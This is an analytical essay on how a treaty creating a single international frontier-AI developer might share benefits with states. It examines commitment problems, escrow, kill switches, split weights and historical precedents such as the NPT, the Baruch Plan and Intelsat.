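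Recipient countries could also use their data to bargain, much as Indonesia did with virus samples. In 2007 it stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers promise part of their pandemic vaccines in advance. A sole AI developer that wanted medical records or recordings of spoken Hausa would have to ask the countries that have them, and those countries could demand training and local jobs in exchange.

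Courses and accounts may not be enough for a country such as India, which has many engineers and good reason to think it could build much stronger models later. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so it can demand favourable terms from a company that competes for customers. A monopoly would have less need to offer such terms. India would therefore probably ask for more, such as jobs for its scientists at the developer and some of the developer's data centres on its own soil. Both would give India skills it could use if it ever left the treaty.

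## Whether states can trust a promise of future benefits

Engineers and data centres in India would still be useful if the organisation broke its promise, but dividends and access to its model could stop. Every state that signed would run this risk, because most of its reward would come after it had closed its frontier programme. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around promised benefits can end up more dependent on outside help than before if the provider withdraws them.

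Sharing also does little to slow a race unless rivals are certain to receive their share. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. If the winner takes everything, each deploys early for fear that another will deploy first. If they split the prize equally, this motive disappears, and each can take time to test its system properly. But the model assumes that whoever comes second will get its share, which a treaty would have to ensure.

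### Time inconsistency and the commitment problem

A government can break a promise that it made sincerely. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, call a policy consistent if the choice in each period is the best one at that time, given past decisions and assuming the government will make its later choices in the same way. The best overall plan is often inconsistent, because although the plan was worth announcing, a different choice is better when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

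In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. Once the houses are built, however, dams become the best remaining choice. People expect this, so they build anyway. The other example, patents, is closer to the bargain behind a sole developer. Before an invention exists, the promise of a patent encourages the research. Afterwards, the public would gain more if everybody could use the invention for free.

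A sole developer would be in the position of a government deciding whether to honour a patent after the invention has been made. It promises benefits to persuade a state to close its programme, but gains very little from further payments once the programme has closed. The government at least has a reason to honour the patent, because cancelling it would discourage future inventors. The developer would have no such reason after every frontier programme had closed, because there would be no other states left to persuade.

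In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, described a similar problem between states. Two states may both prefer a peaceful deal to war, and understand each other's motives perfectly, yet fail to agree because one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and no higher authority can stop it. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 a year. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and will be p₂ in every later year. B attacks now if

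δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here δ is the value B puts on 1 received next year, and c is what a war would cost B. With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and c = 1, B can expect 4 from attacking at once but at most 1.9 from waiting, even if A concedes everything in the first year, because A will use its new strength afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem creates a significant risk of war in the period before one state builds superintelligence. The same reasoning would lead a state to refuse to sign a treaty.

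The problem is especially hard if what a state gives up is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the result was a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. A state that gave up its frontier programme would likewise be giving up what it would need to enforce the bargain.

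### A promise of 15 a year

Suppose, ignoring interest, that a state's programme is worth 10 a year to it for ten years, or 100 in total. The developer offers it 15 a year over the same period, or 150 in total, to stop. Once the state has stopped, it can punish a missed payment only by restarting. A restart in the first year would do the developer 60 of harm, and that figure halves each year as the state's engineers leave and its chips become obsolete. The developer makes each year's payment only if it is no more than the harm a restart would do that year.

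| Year | Payment due | Harm from a restart | Does the developer pay? | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 60 | Yes | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | Yes | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | Yes, just | 45 |
| 4 | 15 | 7.5 | No | 45 |
| 5 to 10 | 15 a year | 3.75 and falling | No | 45 |

By the fourth year the state's programme is so far behind that restarting it would bring almost nothing. The state therefore ends up with 45 instead of 100. Because it can foresee this, it refuses the offer. The developer loses too, because giving the state 15 a year would have been much better for it than facing a rival that could cause it 60 in harm.

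A larger offer doesn't solve the problem, because no fixed yearly payment would get the state more than 60 in total. If the developer promised 30 a year, it would stop after two payments, and if it promised 60 a year, it would stop after one.

Payments that start high and then fall could work. If the developer paid 60, then 30, then 15, it would never have a reason to stop early, and the state would get 105. But a new organisation has little money to share in its first year. The state would also have a reason to cheat after receiving the 60, because the remaining nine years of its programme would be worth up to 90 if it could restart quickly, and the developer would owe it only another 45. The developer therefore also needs a credible promise from the state.

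Another solution is for the state to keep its programme on standby. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests that China could at first halt a programme without dismantling it, so that China could restart it if the United States broke the agreement. If the standby programme keeps the harm from a restart at 18 or more, the developer pays for all ten years and the state gets 150. The state could spend almost 5 a year on the standby programme and still do better than by refusing.

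The standby programmes would make the monopoly less complete, though. A developer that wanted to pause for a few months would have to consider how quickly they could overtake it. A programme that did not advance would also stop being a threat as the developer's models improved. To hold the harm at 18, the programme's engineers would have to keep up with the latest methods, which probably means doing some of the research the treaty is supposed to stop.

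### Deposits, shares and gradual closure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that one either cannot abandon it or would be worse off for doing so. A commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. Most remedies for making the developer's promise credible are meant to leave the developer worse off if it breaks the promise.

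With an escrow, the developer deposits money with a third party and loses it if it breaks the promise. In the example, stopping payments from the fourth year to the tenth would save the developer 105, and a restart would harm it by about 15, so a deposit of about 90 would keep it paying. If the forfeited money goes to the state, a smaller deposit is enough to persuade the state to sign. With a deposit of slightly more than 55, the developer would still stop paying in the fourth year, but the state would have a little over 100 in total.

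*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest consider escrow promising but speculative, and see several difficulties with it. If the depositor gets its money back on a fixed date, it can break its promise the next day. A sum that seems enormous now may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, so they suggest deposits that grow with the economy, or things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. A very powerful country might also take the deposit back by force, unless the third party holding it could destroy it first.

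Equity would turn the promised benefits into property. If all shares earn the same dividend, the developer cannot stop paying one group without stopping everybody's payments or openly breaking its own rules. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have to give up $52 of its own dividends to withhold $10 from the states in good standing. This is stronger protection than a yearly grant, but it would not stop the majority from keeping profits low.

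Intelsat paid its members a return on their capital, which is an encouraging precedent. But no member could have used a communications satellite to become so powerful that the others could not hold it to its promises, as a member might with advanced AI.

Justen also recommends small, reversible steps. Suppose the state closes a tenth of its programme each year and gets a matching part of the 15. If f is the part it has closed, it receives 15f a year, and the part still running could do 60(1 − f) of harm. The developer therefore pays as long as

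15f ≤ 60(1 − f)

This holds until f reaches 0.8. If the state stops closing at that point, it earns 78 in payments and 48 from the part it keeps, a total of 126 over the ten years. Signing is then worthwhile, but the state never closes the last fifth of the programme.

Fearon argues that this kind of problem leads to war over territory only if states cannot trade the land in pieces small enough to avoid greatly changing the odds of winning. AI programmes probably do not divide so neatly. A fifth of a programme's chips may be far too few to train a frontier model, but a fifth of its researchers may know nearly everything that matters.

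### Data centres abroad, shutdown switches and split weights

Patell and Guest suggest using chips as a deposit that a country never has to take back. The country could put many chips in another country, which it does not control, and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. In the example, the developer's potential loss would have to be about 7.5 in the fourth year and almost 15 by the tenth, and a few large data centres might well be enough.

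Forethought would put half of the organisation's computing power in the United States and the other half in other founding countries. This would protect the founders more than other countries. If the developer stopped paying India, India would need Japan or the Netherlands to close a data centre on its behalf, even though those countries might still be receiving their own dividends. India's demand for data centres on its own soil therefore makes sense even if it never wants to train a model.

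The leaders of all nine founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, which Forethought wants in case the United States takes full control after creating AGI. Unlike the threat to restart a programme, the threat to use a switch does not weaken over time. But it is too drastic for minor disputes. Nobody would believe that Canada would shut down hospitals and banks around the world, including its own, over a late dividend. Nine sets of switches also give hackers more opportunities to cause an outage.

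Forethought admits that the United States might not accept such switches. It mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. This threat is smaller but much easier to believe. If a founder's chips produced 15 a year for the developer, losing them would exactly cancel what the developer saved by not paying.

Forethought would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder part of the key. Two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, would have to agree to unlock them. It suggests splitting the key with Shamir's Secret Sharing, which encodes it in a curve. In a simple version, any two of three people can recover the key. If the key is 7, an official can draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One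 point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line can be drawn through it to any value on that axis. Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic and, to require six people, replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

Any four founders could therefore stop the United States from unlocking a new model. They would have this power over each new model, so it would not fade the way a closed programme does. However, somebody has to unlock a model to run it, and the company operating the data centre could then keep a copy. The United States could also train a new model outside the system. Split weights make theft harder and secret use by one government riskier, but do little for a state that only wants its dividend.

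Future chips might enforce some rules themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares them with treaties in which inspectors only check whether states comply. Such treaties would become unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours, because inspectors would report the breach too late. Chips with built-in rules could prevent the breach, and perhaps also reserve a promised amount of computing for each member. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology may take several years to develop.

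### A developer too powerful to punish

Justen's own objection applies to almost all of these remedies. Extremely advanced AI might give the leading country new weapons, enormous wealth and even immunity to nuclear attack, and so let it break nearly any promise with few consequences. If other governments merely believed such AI was possible, they might refuse every deal, even one whose terms they liked.

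In the simplest version of Patell and Guest's model, a promise of restraint is credible only if the country would lose at least as much by breaking it as it could gain by dominating the others. A country planning to cheat would gladly be generous in advance to look harmless, and a sincere one may change its mind later, because it gets a new government or because power tempts the old one. Early payments from a sole developer would therefore be weak evidence of its intentions, although the recipients could keep the money.

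They reply that rivals won't be certain, because rivals may doubt that such an overwhelming advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would want to use it against them. In that case, partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. The same applies to the bargain in the example. A state that expects to get either the full 150 or only 45 should sign if it believes the chance of full payment is above about 52%. A mixture of imperfect remedies might raise its estimate that far.

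They also point out that an advantage may be temporary, so a promise might have to last only until others catch up. This argument is much weaker for a sole developer, because the treaty would forbid everyone else from catching up.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment can change what states stand to gain or lose when their survival is at stake, but that they would still be better off cooperating than racing to superintelligence. If states recognize this, they need only enough confidence that the others will cooperate too, not a huge penalty for breaking the agreement. That confidence may be enough to get a ban, but it does not ensure that anyone pays for it.

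Promises of money are less tempting to break than the promises that Patell and Guest discuss, because a country that withholds a dividend gains only the dividend, while one that breaks a promise not to dominate others may gain an empire. If AI made the developer a hundred times richer, a fixed payment of 15 would matter a hundred times less to it. But the payment would also look tiny beside the developer's wealth, so recipients would want a percentage instead. The amount owed would then grow with the developer's wealth, and so would the temptation to keep it.

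### How earlier promises fared

Countries have given up weapons programmes before in return for promises, some of them partly about money or technology. COVAX, a programme to share Covid-19 vaccines, did not require poorer countries to give up anything, but it was a test of whether promised supplies would arrive.

| Promise | In return for | What happened | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear help, Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force since 1970) | Not building nuclear weapons | Help continues, including a fund of roughly €90 million a year | Benefits |
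| Talks on nuclear disarmament, same treaty | Not building nuclear weapons | About 70,000 warheads in 1986 and 12,000 today, but no agreement to abolish them | A promise to negotiate |
| Fuel oil and two reactors for North Korea (1994) | Freezing plutonium production | Oil until 2002, no reactors | Mainly benefits |
| An end to Libya's isolation (2003) | Ending its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | The US lifted its trade embargo in 2004 and released about $1.3 billion | Benefits |
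| Respect for Ukraine's borders, Budapest Memorandum (1994) | About 1,900 strategic warheads | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022 | A security assurance |
| 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, COVAX (2020) | Nothing from poorer countries | Somewhat over 900 million doses by then | Delivery of benefits |

The 1994 agreement with North Korea is the closest match to the worked example. The United States promised to arrange two reactors by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. North Korea froze its plutonium production but kept the old reactor, so it could restart production. The oil mostly came, though often late. The new reactors, which were supposed to cost $4.6 billion, fell years behind schedule, and workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002.

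That October the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb, and the oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. North Korea restarted its old reactor in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Keeping its programme on standby had secured North Korea the cheap yearly oil deliveries for eight years, but not the expensive reactors, and it made the breakdown much more dangerous. Both sides had good reason to say that the other had broken the deal first.

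People often cite Libya and Ukraine as warnings against giving up a weapons programme. Libya did get most of the economic benefits for doing so. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, complained that they came slowly, and in 2009 he delayed the shipment of Libya's last highly enriched uranium for about a month. He was overthrown in 2011, after NATO intervened in Libya's civil war. Nobody had promised to protect him from a rebellion, but his fall showed other governments that trade would not keep a ruler safe.

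Ukraine also received material benefits. Russia supplied fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the United States advanced Russia $60 million to help start the arrangement. But Russia, which had received the warheads, broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders when it attacked. The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige the United States or Britain to fight for Ukraine. A treaty that offered states dividends would not protect them against an attack like this.

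Nuclear assistance under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than 50 years, which is a good record, but the sums are small. Divided among the roughly 150 countries and territories in the technical programme, the programme's fund comes to about €600,000 each. India stayed outside the treaty and tested nuclear weapons, but in 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with it, so countries that had kept their side of the bargain saw an outsider get much of the reward.

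COVAX is the best guide to what happens when supplies run short. It relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. When infections rose in India in March 2021, the government kept doses at home, which delayed up to 90 million that COVAX had expected by the end of April. COVAX delivered nearly 2 billion doses, but two years late. In an emergency, a country that hosted the developer's data centres could likewise keep their computing power for itself and not consider this a breach of the treaty.

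### Good faith or fixed terms

The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has one article on benefits. It obliges every party to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It names no amount, date, recipient or payer. The treaty's ban on training, by contrast, has an exact threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and applies as soon as the treaty takes effect.

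Such a clause is hard to enforce. The disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also promises negotiations "in good faith". In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states must bring these negotiations to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, later sued several nuclear powers for failing to do so. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight on the case against Britain, and the president cast the deciding vote to dismiss it without ruling on whether Britain had met this obligation.

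A state that felt cheated under Miotti's draft would have even fewer options. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so none can force another into court. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", but that would be hard to argue about a benefit nobody had defined. It must also give six months' notice. In the worked example, the harm from a restart would fall by another 29% during those six months, to about 42, 21 and 11 in the first three years. The developer would then make two payments instead of three before stopping.

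Forethought's draft is much more precise about money, since it fixes the shares of profit. But it doesn't specify when the developer must pay a dividend, and it promises states in good standing "a fair share" of newly valuable resources without defining "fair".

A binding clause would have to specify a minimum payment, a due date and a method of calculation, and let an independent auditor decide whether the developer had paid. If the developer hadn't paid, the deposit should go to the recipient automatically. Patell and Guest mention the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a model for this. If one party reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used this mechanism in 2025, and the sanctions returned within about a month.

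However, the mechanism worked in only one direction. When the United States left the agreement in 2018 under a new president and restored its own sanctions, Iran had no comparable mechanism, and it gradually resumed the nuclear work it had given up. An AI treaty should not leave a state with only that kind of response. If a country responds to a missed dividend by training frontier models again, everyone faces the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. The penalty should therefore be paid from money the developer has already handed over to a third party.

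## Whether benefits could persuade the leading AI powers

Even if the deposits worked and every government expected to receive what the treaty promises, each would still have to decide whether the offer was better than keeping its own programme.

### The joining condition

A state gains by joining if

B + qL > O + R

B is the value of the benefits the treaty offers. L is the loss the state would suffer in a catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of an AI system, and q is how much less likely that catastrophe becomes if the state joins. O is what the state's own programme would earn, and R is the strength relative to its rivals that it would give up by joining. O and R together make up its outside option.

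The figures in this table are invented.

| Billions of dollars a year | State without a programme | Leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits offered (B) | 2 | 500 |
| Danger avoided (qL) | 0 | 200 |
| Earnings of its own programme (O) | 0 | 500 |
| Position relative to rivals (R) | 0 | 400 |
| Gain from joining | 2 | –200 |

The state without a programme signs for a modest payment because it has almost nothing to give up. Its signature barely changes the danger, so q is close to zero. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager explain why R is usually small too in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). Smaller states have accepted limits on weapons because a great power could protect them better than their own weapons could, since their neighbours would probably have matched those weapons.

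In this example, the leading state refuses to sign even though the treaty fully replaces its programme's earnings. A catastrophe would cost it $10,000 billion, and joining reduces the chance of one by two percentage points a year. If it believed the reduction was five points, it would sign for the same compensation. A leading state's fear of catastrophe therefore matters a lot, since there may be no treaty without its signature.

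R depends on what the rival does and on who controls the developer. If China also closed its programme, the United States would lose its lead but could stop worrying about being overtaken. If the United States controlled the developer, it would give up little of its relative strength, while China would give up a great deal.

Money alone could satisfy the United States only if the developer were extremely profitable. Under Forethought's plan the country gets 52% of the profit, so for it to break even, the developer would have to earn about 1.9 times what the United States could earn without it. A monopoly might earn that much, but its customers, many of them American, would pay higher prices as a result.

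### What allies could offer or threaten

Forethought argues that its plan would let the United States entrench its dominance in AI, because the country would largely control the monopoly. Allies would share the cost and contribute researchers who might otherwise hesitate to help one country become all-powerful. Countries in the chip supply chain could supply the project first, or even promise to sell their most advanced chips only to it.

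They could also make threats. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, or sell them to China. Governments could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival together, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European aircraft maker. Forethought also lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

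Many of these threats are weak. Withholding new lithography machines would delay the next chip factories, but America's existing data centres would keep running. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers a joint project without the United States that would combine European lithography machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian energy. But Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China, and it seems doubtful that they could replace it.

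Forethought replies that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep most of the control and so would concede little. That is a fair answer, but it also implies a limit on what the allies could get. The more the allies asked for, the more the United States would test whether they would carry out their threats.

A lot depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity, sharing the cost is a large part of an international project's appeal. If they expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, they would accept much higher costs, and other governments might make much more extreme threats. In January 2026 Forethought thought an international project was more likely if leaders expected an intelligence explosion, but that they were more likely to expect something like electricity.

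### Why the United States chose Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. COMSAT, the company it set up to build one, raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before other governments had signed an agreement. Those governments had not pressed for a joint system, but according to Forethought, the United States committed to one before it had a serious plan for how the system would work.

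One reason was the Cold War. The Soviet Union was ahead in human spaceflight, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. A network imposed by one superpower would have undermined that aim. Washington also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building its own network, which would probably have served mainly rich countries. Finally, any global system needed ground stations on foreign soil and an international agreement on radio frequencies, so some negotiation was unavoidable.

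The Europeans thought about threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best terms they could. The Americans got control of the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, in exchange for a promise to renegotiate later. The Americans lost influence in the renegotiation, as they had expected.

This is good evidence that a leading country may share a valuable technology without being forced to. Forethought adds that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from Taiwan and lithography machines from the Netherlands.

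However, Intelsat required few military concessions from the United States, whose armed forces had their own satellites and whose government kept its monopoly on American rockets. With AI, the early decisions might settle nearly everything, and a country that expected its lead to grow would have less reason to promise a second round of negotiations. Intelsat also failed to persuade the Soviet Union, which stayed out and launched a small competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The United States shared satellites with its friends to beat the Soviet Union, whereas a monopoly on AI would need its rival to agree to join.

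### When fear of losing control is enough

The danger of AI might persuade both rivals even if the benefits were modest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% risk of losing control of its system.

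A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If either loses control, both get −C. The chance of winning depends on the gap in ability between the states and on σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anybody can build superintelligence.

If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] · (1 − e⁻ᵏ) · (1 − P) − 1

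If its rival races, the state pauses only when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (eᵏ − 1) · (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, k is (1 − s)/σ, and P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Depending on these values, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
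- Trust: each would pause if it were sure of the other, but races if it isn't.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- Safe Harmony: both pause.

The next table shows the results when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). C = 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.

| C | Equally capable states | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
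|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

The laggard in the right-hand column has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause, and a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses. The laggard places no value on a safe defeat, so when C is 3, racing is worth the risk.

Benefit sharing can change this result by reducing W. If the laggard could count on half the prize whoever won, it would join the pause at any C above about 1.3, instead of 3.6, so both states would pause at a C of 3. A frightened state might therefore agree to pause in return for benefits far too small to persuade a confident one.

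More uncertainty also makes agreement easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, equally capable states can agree on a pause at any C above about 0.8, instead of 1.6, because a state that isn't sure anyone can win has less reason to take risks.

The pause in this model is much less of a sacrifice than joining a monopoly, because both states can still hope to win after a pause, while a treaty establishing a sole developer would require them to give up that hope. The model also has only two players, who decide once, and treats each government as a single rational actor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though very few of those programmes could afford a frontier model.

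Governments act on their own estimate of C. Roussel and colleagues think this estimate is rising, citing opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. Fear of a rival can grow at the same time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

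Even if two states are both frightened, each needs time to react if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China and finds that it lasts only while each could still respond to a secret advance by the other. In a version where the follower kept racing, two safety limits on the leader made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raised the total risk for the world.

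### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. It would also have promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy, so the plan offered benefits as well as safety. It was based on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had unanimously rejected leaving these activities to governments and relying on inspectors.

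The United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of their stock only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Baruch also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the UN, relied on its veto.

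The Soviets proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy all nuclear weapons and then work out the controls. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

For the Soviet Union, R was far too large for peaceful reactors to make up for. Even after the Americans had scrapped their bombs, they would have known how to build more, and their friends would have had most of the votes in the new authority. A leading country that expects to stay ahead forever has little reason to offer better terms, and the Americans may have overestimated how well they would do without a deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that President Truman insisted the Soviets would "never" get the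 bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had good arguments that they soon would.

A treaty on AI would have one advantage over the Baruch Plan. Each superpower could reasonably feel safer with its own atomic bomb, because a bomb would not escape its control and attack both sides. If governments come to believe that superintelligence could do this, they would no longer see building it first as a way to protect themselves.

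### What the leading powers would give up

Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The great powers signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons, which were more useful, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited systems that hardly worked, and the United States withdrew from it once such defences began to look feasible.

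The record covers too few technologies to show that such a deal is impossible, but AI looks like a hard case. Forethought expects AGI to help with intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and defences, drone control, and weapons research. The only substitute for a national frontier programme would be the sole developer's models, and a state could rely on them for its defence only if its rivals couldn't switch them off.

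The commercial value is also enormous. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November, according to the Associated Press. At $100 billion a year, the payments to all states in good standing in the earlier example would take more than 17 years to match that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated in 2024 that technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A treaty that closed their best laboratories without compensation would reduce the savings of millions of American voters.

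Forethought proposes to reduce these companies' losses by hiring them to build the models. They would keep some income but lose the chance to own the most valuable product in the world. Their investors would also have to trust an organisation in which foreign governments had votes.

Dennis and colleagues add that sharing may become most contentious when AI is most important strategically. Governments may be willing to share a useful chatbot but not a decisive weapon. A leading state can also create a benefit by imposing a restriction, for instance on trade in a technology, and then offering to relax it. The United States could make China such an offer now, since it already controls exports of advanced chips. Relaxing those controls would cost the American treasury nothing, but China could use the chips to train its own models if the treaty collapsed.

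### How help can bring a laggard into the race

Benefits can also make a race more dangerous if they improve a lagging state's chances without persuading it to stop. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) explains how, using a model in which two states gradually learn more about a risky technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it. Deploying the most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both. A state that knows more can achieve the same performance more safely.

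In the model, neither state can share technology, and the laggard catches up through its own research. The point about sharing comes from the paper's discussion of a more open world, in which a state with no chance of winning might gain one.

In a simplified example, the laggard loses 1 unit of value in a disaster and 0.6 units if it loses the race, and it is certain to lose the race if it waits. If it deploys now, the risk of disaster is 11%, a figure from one of the paper's examples.

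| Laggard's technology | Chance of winning if it deploys | Cost of deploying | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Fairly good | 19% | 0.53 | 0.60 |

With poor technology, the laggard stays out of the race because it would run an 11% risk of disaster for very little chance of winning. Some help gives it a real chance of winning, so it takes the same risk. The leader may then rush too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

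If the laggard catches up completely, it can deploy the fairly good technology with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%. It also no longer expects to lose by waiting. Full equality can therefore be safer than a small gap, provided the two states are bitter enemies and the laggard's technology works reasonably well.

If the rivals were less hostile, so that the laggard would lose only 0.3 if it were beaten, it would lose 0.32 by deploying the fairly good technology and 0.30 by waiting, so it would wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* states the general result that a laggard in a moderately hostile race stays out unless it catches up. In such a race, the risk comes from the laggard catching up.

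Sharing safety research can have a similar effect. In one example with fairly low hostility, both states avoid the most powerful version of the technology, even when neither is ahead, if its risk of causing a disaster is above about 20%. If better safety methods bring that risk below about 17%, both states deploy that version at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall risk again.

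In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They were playing a game, though, and a government risking its own population may be more careful.

If everyone obeyed a ban, there would be no race for a laggard to enter. The danger arises while programmes are still closing, or if the treaty collapses after the laggard has learnt a lot. In those cases, a partial offer to China might be worse than either no offer or a very generous one.

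*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a companion paper, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In it, the leader can share knowledge, and the laggard agrees to stop its own research in return. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes. The laggard saves the cost of research and avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, and the leader is certain to reach the decisive breakthrough first.

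This works where yearly payments fail, because the laggard never falls so far behind that its threat to resume the race stops being credible. But if AI is already very valuable and the final prize is large, it works only when the gap is moderate, because a laggard that is too close prefers to race and a leader that is too far ahead sees no need to share. If ordinary AI is valuable enough, it fails whatever the size of the gap.

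Applying this to a monopoly would mean giving China a steady supply of fairly recent training methods, which is power sharing. China would also have to accept that the other side finished first.

### What the two governments said and signed in 2026

| | What it has said | What it signed or brokered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | International dialogue on AI must not lead to global governance | A White House accord with American companies |
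| China | It wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 | An agreement to set up an international organisation for AI cooperation |

Kratsios made the American statement to the UN Security Council in September. An international monopoly on frontier AI would be about as strong a form of global governance as anyone has proposed.

Days later, on 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, no foreign government is a party to them, and they don't stop anyone from training a larger model.

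The Accord could still be useful to a later treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments would accept monitoring of companies more easily than of their own laboratories. If the auditors do good work, the United States could let them show other governments that American companies were keeping to a limit, though it has not yet offered to do so.

China's goal of leading in AI by 2030 dates from a plan its State Council published in 2017. China has also signed an agreement about sharing AI through an organisation it helped to found in July. The organisation promises its members cooperation and technology but does not ask anyone to stop training frontier models.

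China trails the United States by much more in computing power than in model capability. In November Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023.

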